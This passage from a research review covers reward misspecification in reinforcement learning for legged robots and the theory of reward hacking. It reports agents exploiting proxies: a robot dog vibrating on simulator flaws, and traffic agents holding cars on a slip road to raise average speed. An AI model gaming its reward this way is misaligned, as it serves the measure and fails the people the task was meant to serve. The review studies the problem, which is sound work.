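The policy with no style reward moved by vibrating its feet against the ground at high speed. At 0.4 metres per second, it used about 13 times as much energy per metre as the policy with the learned style. Multiplying energy per metre by speed gives the power output, which rose by only about 40 per cent as the vibrating robot's speed almost quadrupled, but more than quadrupled for the robot with the learned style. This shows that the vibration had little to do with the distance covered. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the vibration partly to inaccuracies in the simulator's physics, and they considered it too violent to try on a real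 robot. The policy with the learned style worked on real hardware, where the robot changed from a pace to a canter when its commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

Yet the vibrating policy followed its commands very well, and from 0.8 metres per second upwards its average speed was the closest of the three. The task reward therefore differed slightly between these policies. At 1.6 metres per second, the velocity term, which has a weight of 1, is about 0.99 for the vibrating robot and 0.92 for the one with the learned style, based on average speeds. An optimiser can exploit a difference of that size, as it did with the invented walker's lead of 0.05. This does not show that vibrating follows commands better than every natural gait, because training also optimised the two styled policies for other things. A dog-like gait that tracks speed just as closely may well exist, but the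 task reward alone did not steer training towards it.

The weights may also explain why the robot with the learned style fell short of every commanded speed, and by more at the two higher speeds. Falling 0.08 short at 1.6 metres per second lowers the total reward per step by about 0.03, and a rise of 0.04 in the style reward offsets this. Training with the learned style also began each episode in a pose taken from the dog. If the other two policies did not start this way, the starting poses may account for some of the improvement, as they did for the humanoid that skipped sideways.

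### Hand-written terms as a list of artifacts

Escontrela and colleagues note that most of the 13 hand-written terms penalise behaviour that an under-specified reward produces, so the list can serve as a catalogue of artifacts. The list gives only formulas, so the right-hand column here is an interpretation of what each one discourages.

| What the term measures | Behaviour it suppresses |
|---|---|
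| Vertical speed of the body | Bouncing |
| Rate of roll and pitch | Rocking |
| Joint acceleration, and change in action between steps | Vibrating and twitching |
| Contact by any part other than the feet | Crawling, or resting on the knees |
| Joint angles beyond set limits | Bracing a leg against the end of its range |
| Time each foot spends in the air (a bonus) | Tiny, rapid steps |
| Contact force above a threshold | Stamping |

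The terms have different units, and their weights run from −10 for exceeding a joint's range to −0.00000025 for joint acceleration. A designer has to find the weights by trial and error, and often start again for a new robot.

Humanoids need further reward terms. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) describes a reward for keeping the knees about 0.27 metres apart, which reduces inward knee collapse, and a penalty for bringing the feet too close together. In *TAGA*, a system for humanoids on difficult ground, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise feet that slide while bearing weight or strike something side-on, and arms that stray from their default position. They also penalise uneven timing between the feet, which discourages limping.

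Li and colleagues used 29 hand-written terms, along with a style reward learned from human motion capture and mirrored copies of the training data to encourage symmetry. They then removed only the style reward. In simulation, success on six kinds of difficult ground fell by just 0.5 to 3.9 percentage points, but the robot now walked with its legs constantly bent, its knees sometimes collapsed inwards, and it took short, shuffling steps. This is strong evidence for under-specification, since even 29 terms left room for gaits that did the job about equally well but looked quite different. The gaits were judged by eye, not by a measured score. On the real robot, the policy trained without the style reward coped much less well with small disturbances.

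### Crouching and other side effects of added terms

Adding terms is an awkward remedy because each new term can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Crouched walking in humanoids may be an example. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) observe in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* that gaits from reinforcement learning "often appear overly crouched". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same on slopes in *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains*, and compared it to the "Groucho gait", a biomechanics term for moving with deeply bent knees. They blame generic rewards for survival and for following commands. A low body is harder to tip over, so crouching helps the robot keep earning the reward for staying up, and a velocity reward does not penalise bent knees.

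Their own method began with another added term, a reward for balance. The reward tracks the point where the combined effect of gravity and the body's acceleration meets the slope, and it increases as that point gets closer to the supporting feet. A policy trained only in this first stage completed every trial on a 20-degree test track, but it crouched. Its centre of mass averaged 0.535 metres above the ground, compared with 0.669 for the full method, which adds terms for posture and gait. It also took 67.6 seconds to finish, compared with 53.7. When Chen and colleagues removed the balance term from the full method, the body rose to 0.720 metres and the success rate fell from 98.2 to 55.6 per cent. This suggests that the balance term pushes the body down and that the robot needed that term.

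The balance term cannot be the whole cause, because a standard reward published by the robot's maker, Unitree, lacks that term and also produced a crouch. Peng and colleagues do not blame added terms at all. The most likely explanation is that both matter, because rewards for survival and balance favour a low body and the lack of any posture term lets the robot adopt one. How bad the crouch was is also debatable. Chen and colleagues argue that crouching increases the load on the hips and knees, but in their test the crouching policy used a third less energy per metre than the full method and had a lower peak knee torque. Its clear drawbacks in that test were its speed and appearance.

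Both teams responded by adding more terms to the reward. Peng and colleagues rewarded straight knees in the supporting leg, a strong push-off when running, and arm movements that cancel the twist produced by the legs. Chen and colleagues set a target body height that varies with the slope, and encouraged the robot to drive from the hips uphill and brake with the knees downhill. With these additions, Chen and colleagues' robot completed a 30-degree track in 77 per cent of trials in the main comparison, while none of the three rival methods completed it.

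Hand-written reward terms also need exceptions, because a movement that looks wrong on flat ground may be right elsewhere. Li and colleagues penalise a tilted torso, but they have to switch this penalty off on uneven ground, where leaning is natural. They also penalise having both feet in the air, although their robot jumps gaps of 1.2 metres.

Learned style rewards have a similar weakness. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *T-GMP* that a fixed style reward penalises the departures from normal walking that difficult ground requires. In their simulations, an ordinary learned style reward improved results on five kinds of terrain but worsened them on two, including descending stairs, where success fell from 85.6 to 82.6 per cent. They therefore gave the discriminator a map of the local ground and compared the robot with movements suited to it, so that stretching out the arms counts as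 natural on a narrow beam. With this change and a hand-written penalty for poor foot placement, success on descending stairs rose to 93.8 per cent. Without the penalty it was 85.9 per cent, so most of the gain on stairs came from the penalty.

The result also depends on what the discriminator can observe. When Merel and colleagues gave theirs every joint angle, their humanoid's arms jerked, which they attributed to noise in the recordings and physical differences between the person and the simulated body. The movement improved greatly when the discriminator received only the positions of the head, hands and feet relative to the pelvis, and readings of the body's overall motion. Still, some policies trained to get up from the floor repeatedly got up and fell.

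### Style terms in current practice

Most recent humanoid systems use hand-written style terms, often alongside learned ones. *Learning to Walk in Costume*, a 2025 paper on humanoids in bulky outfits, reports that a learned style reward alone was not enough. Without extra terms rewarding foot height or penalising stumbling, the robot stepped faster and struck the ground with dangerous force. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the goose-stepping reward includes terms for straight legs, calf lift and foot kick, with weights of 12, 8 and 6, compared with 8 for following the commanded forward speed. The humanoid walking reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 17 terms, and symmetry between the legs counts for as much as forward speed does at its highest setting.

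*FORGE* (2026) describes an especially clear case of under-specification. Its first training stage uses a simplified model of the body that ignores the weight of the limbs, so the position of the hands barely affects how the model moves. This stage still rewards the hands for following a preset swing, because the second stage, which trains the whole body, benefits from an example that resembles human walking.

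However, long lists of reward terms may not always be necessary. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and reports robust and natural movement with fewer than 10. The designers added a term only when they found they needed it, and randomly pushed the robot during training, which made it more robust on real hardware. A more demanding training environment may therefore be able to replace some of the terms in longer rewards.

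## The view that simple rewards and varied environments give better behaviour

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017) makes the best-known case for letting the environment replace reward terms. Designers at the time tuned walking rewards by hand, and slight changes to them could produce unexpected results. Heess and colleagues at DeepMind suggested that this sensitivity might be "a kind of overfitting". An agent that practises only on flat ground can settle on an idiosyncratic gait that works there. Because that gait earns about as much as a sounder one, small details of the reward determine which one the agent learns. Varied ground makes the fragile gait fail more often, which widens the difference in return.

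On flat ground, the invented walker's flailing gait returned 235 and its upright gait 230. Suppose that on rough ground the walker falls once in 1,000 steps on average when flailing and once in 10,000 when upright, and that a fall ends the episode. Flailing now returns about 214 and upright walking about 228, so upright walking is ahead by 14 with no change to the reward. But if both gaits fall once in 1,000 steps, flailing still returns more, 214 to 209. Varied terrain therefore discourages an odd gait only if its oddness also makes the walker more likely to fall.

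There is good evidence that narrow training produces fragile gaits. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that a simulated walker trained in the usual way, always starting upright, walked well but could not get up after a small push knocked it down. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the starting pose. A walker trained from nearly identical poses scored 2,459 when tested from those poses, but only 199 when its joints started at random angles within half their range. A walker trained on the wider range of poses scored 1,792 in the second test. The effect was much smaller for naturally stable bodies.

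Neither study measured whether the sturdier gaits looked better. Rajeswaran and colleagues do report more realistic motion, but they credit it to making the bodies heavier or their joints weaker. Reda and colleagues likewise warn that strong joints tend to produce unnatural movement, although a body that is too weak may never learn to walk. Because the motors count as part of the environment, adjusting their strength can also improve behaviour without adding a reward term.

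### Obstacle courses for three bodies

Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies and kept each body's reward the same on every terrain. Each reward was mainly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort.

| Body | Powered joints | Reward per m/s of speed | Other terms at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar walker (two legs, no sideways movement) | 6 | 10 | Up to 0.5 for an upright torso; a charge for each metre the torso's height above the feet differs from 1.2; −10 if that height is below 0.3 metres |
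| Quadruped | 8 | 1 | Up to 0.05 for an upright torso |
| Humanoid | 21 | 1, usually up to 4 m/s | 0.02 for not falling; small charges for speed and for leaving the centre of the track |

The courses contained hurdles, gaps, rough ground, walls to steer round, and raised platforms to jump onto or crouch under. The program generated a new course for every episode, so an agent could not memorise one. The policy received height measurements of the ground ahead.

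The planar walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to turn left and right around walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to go around. None of the rewards had a term for jumping, crouching or turning. The environment made these skills necessary for moving forward, and both bodies learned them with little variation between random seeds.

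A second experiment tested whether the order of the obstacles mattered. An untrained agent is very unlikely to clear a tall hurdle by chance, so Heess and colleagues trained one planar walker on courses where the hurdles grew taller along the track, and another on courses that mixed low and high hurdles throughout. The walker trained on the gradually harder courses improved faster on both easy and hard test courses.

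They then compared policies trained on hurdles with policies trained on flat ground, in conditions new to both: different friction, rubble, slopes, and stronger or weaker joints. The hurdle-trained policies tended to do better, in some cases by a wide margin. These comparisons used representative policies instead of averages over many runs. They also measured return, so they support the claim about robustness more than any claim about how the gaits looked.

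The team reported that the humanoid did worse. It was prone to "exploit redundancies in the task specification" or get stuck in local optima, and the resulting gaits were "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Different random seeds gave very different gaits under identical settings. Some of these differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggests that the agent was stuck in a local optimum. The rest suggest that it had found another solution that was about as good.

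Those equally good solutions are a problem for the overfitting argument, because they mean the reward was still under-specified on varied ground. This is probably because obstacles test some parts of the body much more than others. A hurdle will trip a humanoid that drags its feet but won't hinder one that waves its arms. Heess and colleagues did obtain several humanoids for each terrain that performed well and looked good, and they explicitly did not claim that varied environments would be sufficient.

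### How simple the reward was

These rewards already contain some shaping, but the amounts are small. The planar walker's reward specifies a torso height and an upright posture, and the humanoid's includes a bonus for not falling. A fully upright torso adds as much to the planar walker's reward as an extra 0.05 metres per second of speed, and the humanoid's bonus is equivalent to 0.02 metres per second.

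The rules for ending an episode probably had more influence. Heess and colleagues tried two such rules for the humanoid, and one stopped the episode when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Under that rule, a crawling humanoid would have earned almost nothing at any speed, because it would have lost all later reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that the designers of the standard benchmarks used narrow starting states and termination rules "to shape the behavior".

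A larger survival bonus can also matter a great deal. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per time step, then compared the scores without counting the bonus. The walker fell forward and never found a basic gait when it had no bonus, and it balanced without ever taking a step when the bonus was 5. The standard bonus of 1 did much better than either, and Reda and colleagues call it "a critical form of reward shaping".

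This result depends partly on the learning method. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained policies by making random changes to their parameters and moving towards the changes that scored well. In the benchmark they used, a humanoid received a reward of 5 for each step it stayed up, so standing still for 1,000 steps scored nearly 5,000, and their method found policies that did this. When they removed this shaping bonus during training, the method learned to move, but across 100 random seeds some of the humanoids still hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

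So the rewards used by Heess and colleagues were simple mainly by comparison with the 13 to 29 hand-written terms used for later robots. The objection refutes the claim that a designer can do without shaping. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that varied ground can teach skills for which the reward has no term, since the posture terms did not specify when the walker should jump.

### Rewarding position instead of velocity

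Even a reward with no style terms can favour a particular gait. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, argue that velocity rewards heavily bias four-legged robots towards a steady trot. Such rewards also favour many small steps, which make the body sway less. Designers then add a reward for keeping each foot in the air longer to correct the small steps. A velocity reward constrains the body's motion more than most tasks require. A robot that has to jump a gap, for instance, must speed up before the jump and slow down after it.

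Rudin and colleagues instead gave their robot, the four-legged ANYmal, a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to reach it. The task reward was zero for the first five seconds. During the last second it was

$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{T_r}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \lVert x - x^* \rVert^2}$$

where x is the robot's position, x* is the target and T_r is the length of the reward period, here one second. The robot could choose its own path, speed and gait, provided that it was at the target by the end. Penalties for effort, collisions and abrupt movement applied throughout, but they no longer competed with the task at every step. A robot with time to spare could move gently and still collect the full task reward.

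The team compared this reward with two others, one for tracking velocity and one that rewarded closeness to the target at every step. The table gives the hardest version of each obstacle that the simulated robot crossed in at least 95 per cent of trials.

| Obstacle | Velocity | Position at every step | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair height (m) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Slope (degrees) | 35 | 21 | 48 |
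| Gap width (m) | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| Pit depth (m) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

When rewarded for its final position, the robot developed an asymmetric, three-phase gait and took larger steps without any reward for foot air time. The team describes its motion as generally looking more natural. It used less energy than the velocity-tracking robot at low speeds and about the same at high speeds. When the robot was instead rewarded for closeness to the target at every time step, it hurried, and the team judged the motion too aggressive to try on the physical robot.

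The new reward also produced artifacts. If the reward period was too short, the robot jumped or leaned towards the target at the last moment. It also learned to wait and then sprint, because with discounting, delaying the effort of walking gave a higher return. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still far from the target. They also needed a reward for heading towards the target, which the program removed once the task reward reached half its maximum.

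The robot still learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, and turned round when it should have stepped sideways or backwards. The direction differed between training runs, and the team suspects a local optimum. Training was also less stable than with the velocity reward, and changing the random seed could make a run fail.

### Hopping, rocking and drifting

Two studies from 2025 show what can happen when a sparse reward specifies too little of the desired behaviour. Sripada and Warrier (2025), in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, built a small robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. Its four legs sit side by side, swing at the hip and change length. It can walk, or arrange its legs like the spokes of a wheel and roll. In simulation, it learned to walk with a reward for progress towards a goal, a bonus for staying upright and penalties for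 effort.

Rolling was much harder to obtain. Sripada and Warrier added a reward for spinning, but no weighting of the terms produced a proper roll. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, the robot made frog-like hops, twisting as it went. When the spin reward dominated, it rocked in place and went nowhere. It rolled only after they locked the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, which made the legs into a wheel before training began. (They also list the frog hop among the novel gaits that learning discovered, so whether it was an artifact depends on whether one wanted a roll.)

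Varied terrain did not help Sripada and Warrier's robot learn to roll either. When they trained it on random terrain, it always learned to walk. A policy that had learned to roll on flat ground worked on terrain with height variations of up to 1 centimetre, succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres, and failed beyond that. As Heess and colleagues argued, varied terrain removes fragile gaits, but here it removed rolling, the gait the designers wanted.

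Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid on flat ground with a reward for forward velocity alone. It took asymmetric strides and didn't lift its feet high enough. They then added a learned style reward based on the motion of a much simpler model, a single mass on two springy legs. At 4 metres per second, this reduced the average error in the positions of the pelvis and feet by 44.4 per cent. They measured the error against the same simple model the humanoid had learned to imitate, so the figure overstates how much more natural the gait became. The bad gaits are also what one would expect from the overfitting argument, since the ground was flat.

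A more direct test is to remove a reward term and leave the rest of the training unchanged. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) reports such a test on a small two-legged robot. Without the terms for walking in a straight line, the total reward rose by 4 per cent, partly because the total included fewer penalties. The robot also got further on the slopes used in training, but it did so by drifting sideways.

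### Which terms the environment can replace

These cases differ in whether bad behaviour still made the robot fail after a reward term was removed. Rudin and colleagues dropped a demand for steady velocity that the task did not need, and a robot that moved badly still failed to reach its target. The small biped's slopes did not penalise drifting, so only its straight-line terms had prevented it. A designer can therefore safely remove a term if the behaviour it discourages also makes the robot fail at the task in its training environment.

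*RMA* (2021), a system for legged robots, used uneven ground in place of the rewards that earlier work had given for lifting the feet and withstanding pushes. A robot that drags its feet on such ground will trip. The system's reward still had at least ten terms, including penalties for jerky movement and slipping feet. When all these terms applied in full from the start, the robot learned to stay where it was.

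Other behaviours need their own reward term whatever the terrain. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) used one short reward for 11 gaits on every kind of ground, but had to add a term for body angle to make the robot walk on two legs. Rough ground may even encourage crouching, because stability matters more there.

Current humanoid systems combine varied terrain with shaped rewards. Even the short reward in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* includes terms for staying up and lifting the feet, and penalties for a tilted torso, crossed feet and unusual joint angles. The episode also ends if anything but a foot touches the ground. In *CoRe-MoE* (2026), a system that trains humanoids on many terrains, the reward for staying up has a weight of 3, compared with 2 for following the commanded velocity. *CoRe-MoE* also penalises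 the robot for standing still when told to move.

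## The view that any imperfect reward fails when optimised hard enough

The most general of the four explanations is that training an agent on any proxy reward will eventually cause problems, because every proxy differs from the true reward somewhere and a strong enough optimiser will find the difference. On this view, removing a faulty bonus, adding a posture term or roughening the ground is not a complete fix, since the agent is still trained on a proxy.

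Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Exam results are a fair measure of knowledge because students who know more tend to score higher. But students under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises their scores without improving their knowledge.

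### How harder selection can lower the true value

Suppose a designer draws some gaits at random from a huge pool and keeps the one with the highest measured score. The pool (again invented) contains three kinds of gait.

| Gait | Share of pool | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumbling | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Steady walking | 29% | 2 | 2 |
| Sliding along by a fault in the simulator | 1% | 3 | 0 |

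Across the pool, the measured score and the true value have a correlation of 0.80, which most designers would be happy with. The averages for the gait that the designer keeps are:

| Gaits drawn | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

A draw of eight gaits seldom includes a slider, so selection mostly picks walking over stumbling. A draw of 100 includes at least one slider 63 per cent of the time, and selection then always picks a slider. The measured score rises as the draw grows, so a designer who watches only that number sees steady progress. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar small example, in which a reward that looks predictive in training still lowers the share of acceptable results.

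True value can keep rising under harder selection, however. Suppose instead that true value and measurement error are independent and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A gait that measures 4 points above average is then truly 2 points above average in expectation, and one that measures 6 points above is truly 3 points above. Harder selection keeps helping, but only half as much as it appears to. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that as very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, further selection first stops helping and then does harm. The damage therefore depends on how large the errors are among the highest-scoring behaviours, and a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour gives little information about that.

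### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out this kind of failure altogether. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of allowed policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

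Two rewards are hackable if switching from one allowed policy π to another, π′, can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. If no two allowed policies conflict in this way, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as conflicts, so a proxy may give the same return to two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen.

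That holds only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. Suppose instead that it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, it earns 0.5 from the attic-and-bedroom proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it cleans just the attic, it earns 1 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues considered the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities. They proved that two rewards are unhackable over this set only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and equivalent rewards put all policies in the same order. Unless one of the rewards is trivial, a proxy that gets the order even slightly wrong is therefore hackable.

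The proof represents each policy by its discounted visit counts. F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is a weighted sum of these counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Because the sum is linear, each reward is like an evenly sloping hillside over the space of visit counts, with return as the height. If two hillsides slope in different directions, some short step goes up one and down the other. Any set that includes a policy and every small adjustment to it contains such a step. This is true of the set of all policies, the policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and the policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The conflict is therefore not limited to absurd policies that nobody would train.

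### Why the set of allowed policies matters

The result for finite sets of policies is more favourable. For any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that orders the policies differently and yet is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues find one by starting from the true reward and changing it gradually. Because a finite set has gaps between its policies, their order stays the same until two of them tie. A proxy taken at that point ranks those two policies as equal but does not reverse the order of any pair.

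*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can rank them as the true reward does, reverse that order or tie them, and a tie makes the proxy trivial. The correction is minor, and most sets of three or more policies meet the condition.

The same proxy can be safe for one set of policies and hackable for another, as in the coin toss example. If a designer removes from the pool the 1 per cent of gaits that exploit the simulator, the measured score equals the true value for every remaining gait, even though the reward is unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to the minimum of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the proxy, and its guarantee covers only those two.

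The theorem for finite sets promises only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the one a designer has written may not be it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies or limiting the optimisation. (A penalty for straying from a reference policy is a soft limit on the policies.)

### Experiments with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents do worse when trained on faulty rewards. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them by a separate true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural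 networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No fall |
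| Epidemic | No political cost | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Gradual fall |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt drops phase transitions, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with large networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The people in those cars never got to work, but the average speed rose because motorway cars greatly outnumber merging ones.

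These jumps were hard to predict from performance at smaller sizes. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector performed near or below chance on at least one task. The correlation between proxy and true reward was also a poor warning sign, since it was positive in most cases, including several where the true reward fell.

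Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline count suggests. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. A doctor might call this a success, but Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because they base the true reward on cost, taking the standpoint of a patient who can't easily afford treatment.

They also tried three other ways of making agents more capable. Longer training gave the pattern that Goodhart's law predicts. On Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, although larger networks had caused no fall with that proxy. Finer control of the cars and better information about infections also lowered the true reward, but Goodhart's law alone does not explain this because the proxy reward did not clearly rise.

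### The geometry of the drop

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the rise and fall is before looking for its cause. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxies with increasing amounts of error by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. Harder optimisation made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

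Their explanation uses the same space of visit counts. An agent can't be in two places at once, so only some combinations of visit counts are possible, and these form a solid with flat faces. Optimising a proxy means moving through this solid in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

A flat map can illustrate the failure. Suppose the proxy rises fastest due north, and the true reward rises fastest 40 degrees west of north. Each step north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.77 (the cosine of 40°) to the true reward. Eventually the agent reaches a wall, which marks the limit of what is possible. If the wall runs 70 degrees east of north, the agent can keep raising the proxy only by following the wall in that direction. Each step now adds 0.34 to the proxy but subtracts 0.34 from the true reward, because the path points 110 degrees away from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest.

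If the true reward had pointed only 10 degrees west of north, following the wall would still have raised it. The true reward is therefore less likely to drop when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. The risk of a drop grows with longer optimisation, because the path keeps meeting new walls and each one turns it further from the proxy's direction.

This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at the first policy π_i for which

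$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < g \sin\theta$$

The left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of distance moved, and g is the gain per unit in the proxy's steepest direction. On the map, g is 1, so a limit of 40° gives a threshold of sin 40°, or 0.64, and the rule stops training at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.34. With a limit of 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and training continues.

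The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. This is because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most of them would still be rising. The rule also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate for anything as complicated as a walking robot. The designer must also set a limit on the angle, which nobody can measure without some access to the true reward. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

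### Whether added terms narrow the gap

Karwowski and colleagues show that the angle between two rewards is zero exactly when they order all policies identically. Potential-based shaping doesn't change how a reward orders policies, so it leaves the angle between the proxy and the true reward unchanged. Adding other terms can increase or decrease the angle.

As a rough illustration, suppose the true reward values speed and posture equally. The designer can also reward the time each foot spends in the air, which has no value in itself. If policies can vary all three independently and on the same scale, the angles are as follows.

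| Proxy reward | Angle to the true reward |
|---|---|
| Speed | 45° |
| Speed + half-weight posture | 18° |
| Speed + posture at four times the right weight | 31° |
| Speed + foot air time | 60° |
| Speed + posture + foot air time | 35° |

A posture term helps here even when its weight is badly wrong, because leaving it out is worse. A term that rewards something of no value widens the gap. The results of Pan and colleagues are consistent with this, though they cover only nine cases. Wrong weights lowered the true reward in one of four cases. Measuring the wrong thing, or leaving something out, lowered it in three of four, and measuring speed on only part of the road lowered it in the one case tested.

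In practice, policies cannot vary reward terms independently. The balance term that kept humanoids upright on slopes also made them crouch. Adding it moves the proxy closer to the true reward in one respect and further away in another, and the net effect depends on the robot and the ground.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that improving a proxy cannot make it safe over all stochastic policies unless it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This is a reason to be cautious about using the theorem to guide design, because it puts a proxy at an angle of 1 degree from the true reward in the same class as one at 60 degrees. The nearer proxy is much less likely to cause a drop in true reward, and the designer can safely train on it for longer.

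### Later tests and extensions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition of an unhackable reward too restrictive to be useful. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy does.

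They retested three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where less negative is better.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |

The same thing happened in a small grid puzzle and in a language-model task. In the insulin task, Laidlaw and colleagues roughly swapped the two rewards, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. Optimising for cost then harmed health, whereas optimising for health had previously raised costs. The results confirm that the effect can be large, but they don't show how common it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected hacking.

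Later work applies the pessimism of the early-stopping rule in other ways. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In five environments, this gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem from rewards to simulators, where most robots are trained. If a simulator ranks policies differently from the real world, then among all stochastic policies there is one that earns more reward than another in simulation but less in reality. The vibrating robot dog may be an example, since its designers attributed the vibration partly to inaccurate simulated physics. For simulators, even limiting the choice to a finite set of policies does not, in general, guarantee that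 such reversals are absent.

The same paper calculates how large such a reversal can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most one part in a thousand, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies whose returns differ by about 0.09, out of a possible 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference can be about 9 out of a possible 100, because small errors in the physics build up when the agent looks further ahead.

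### Whether training will find the failure

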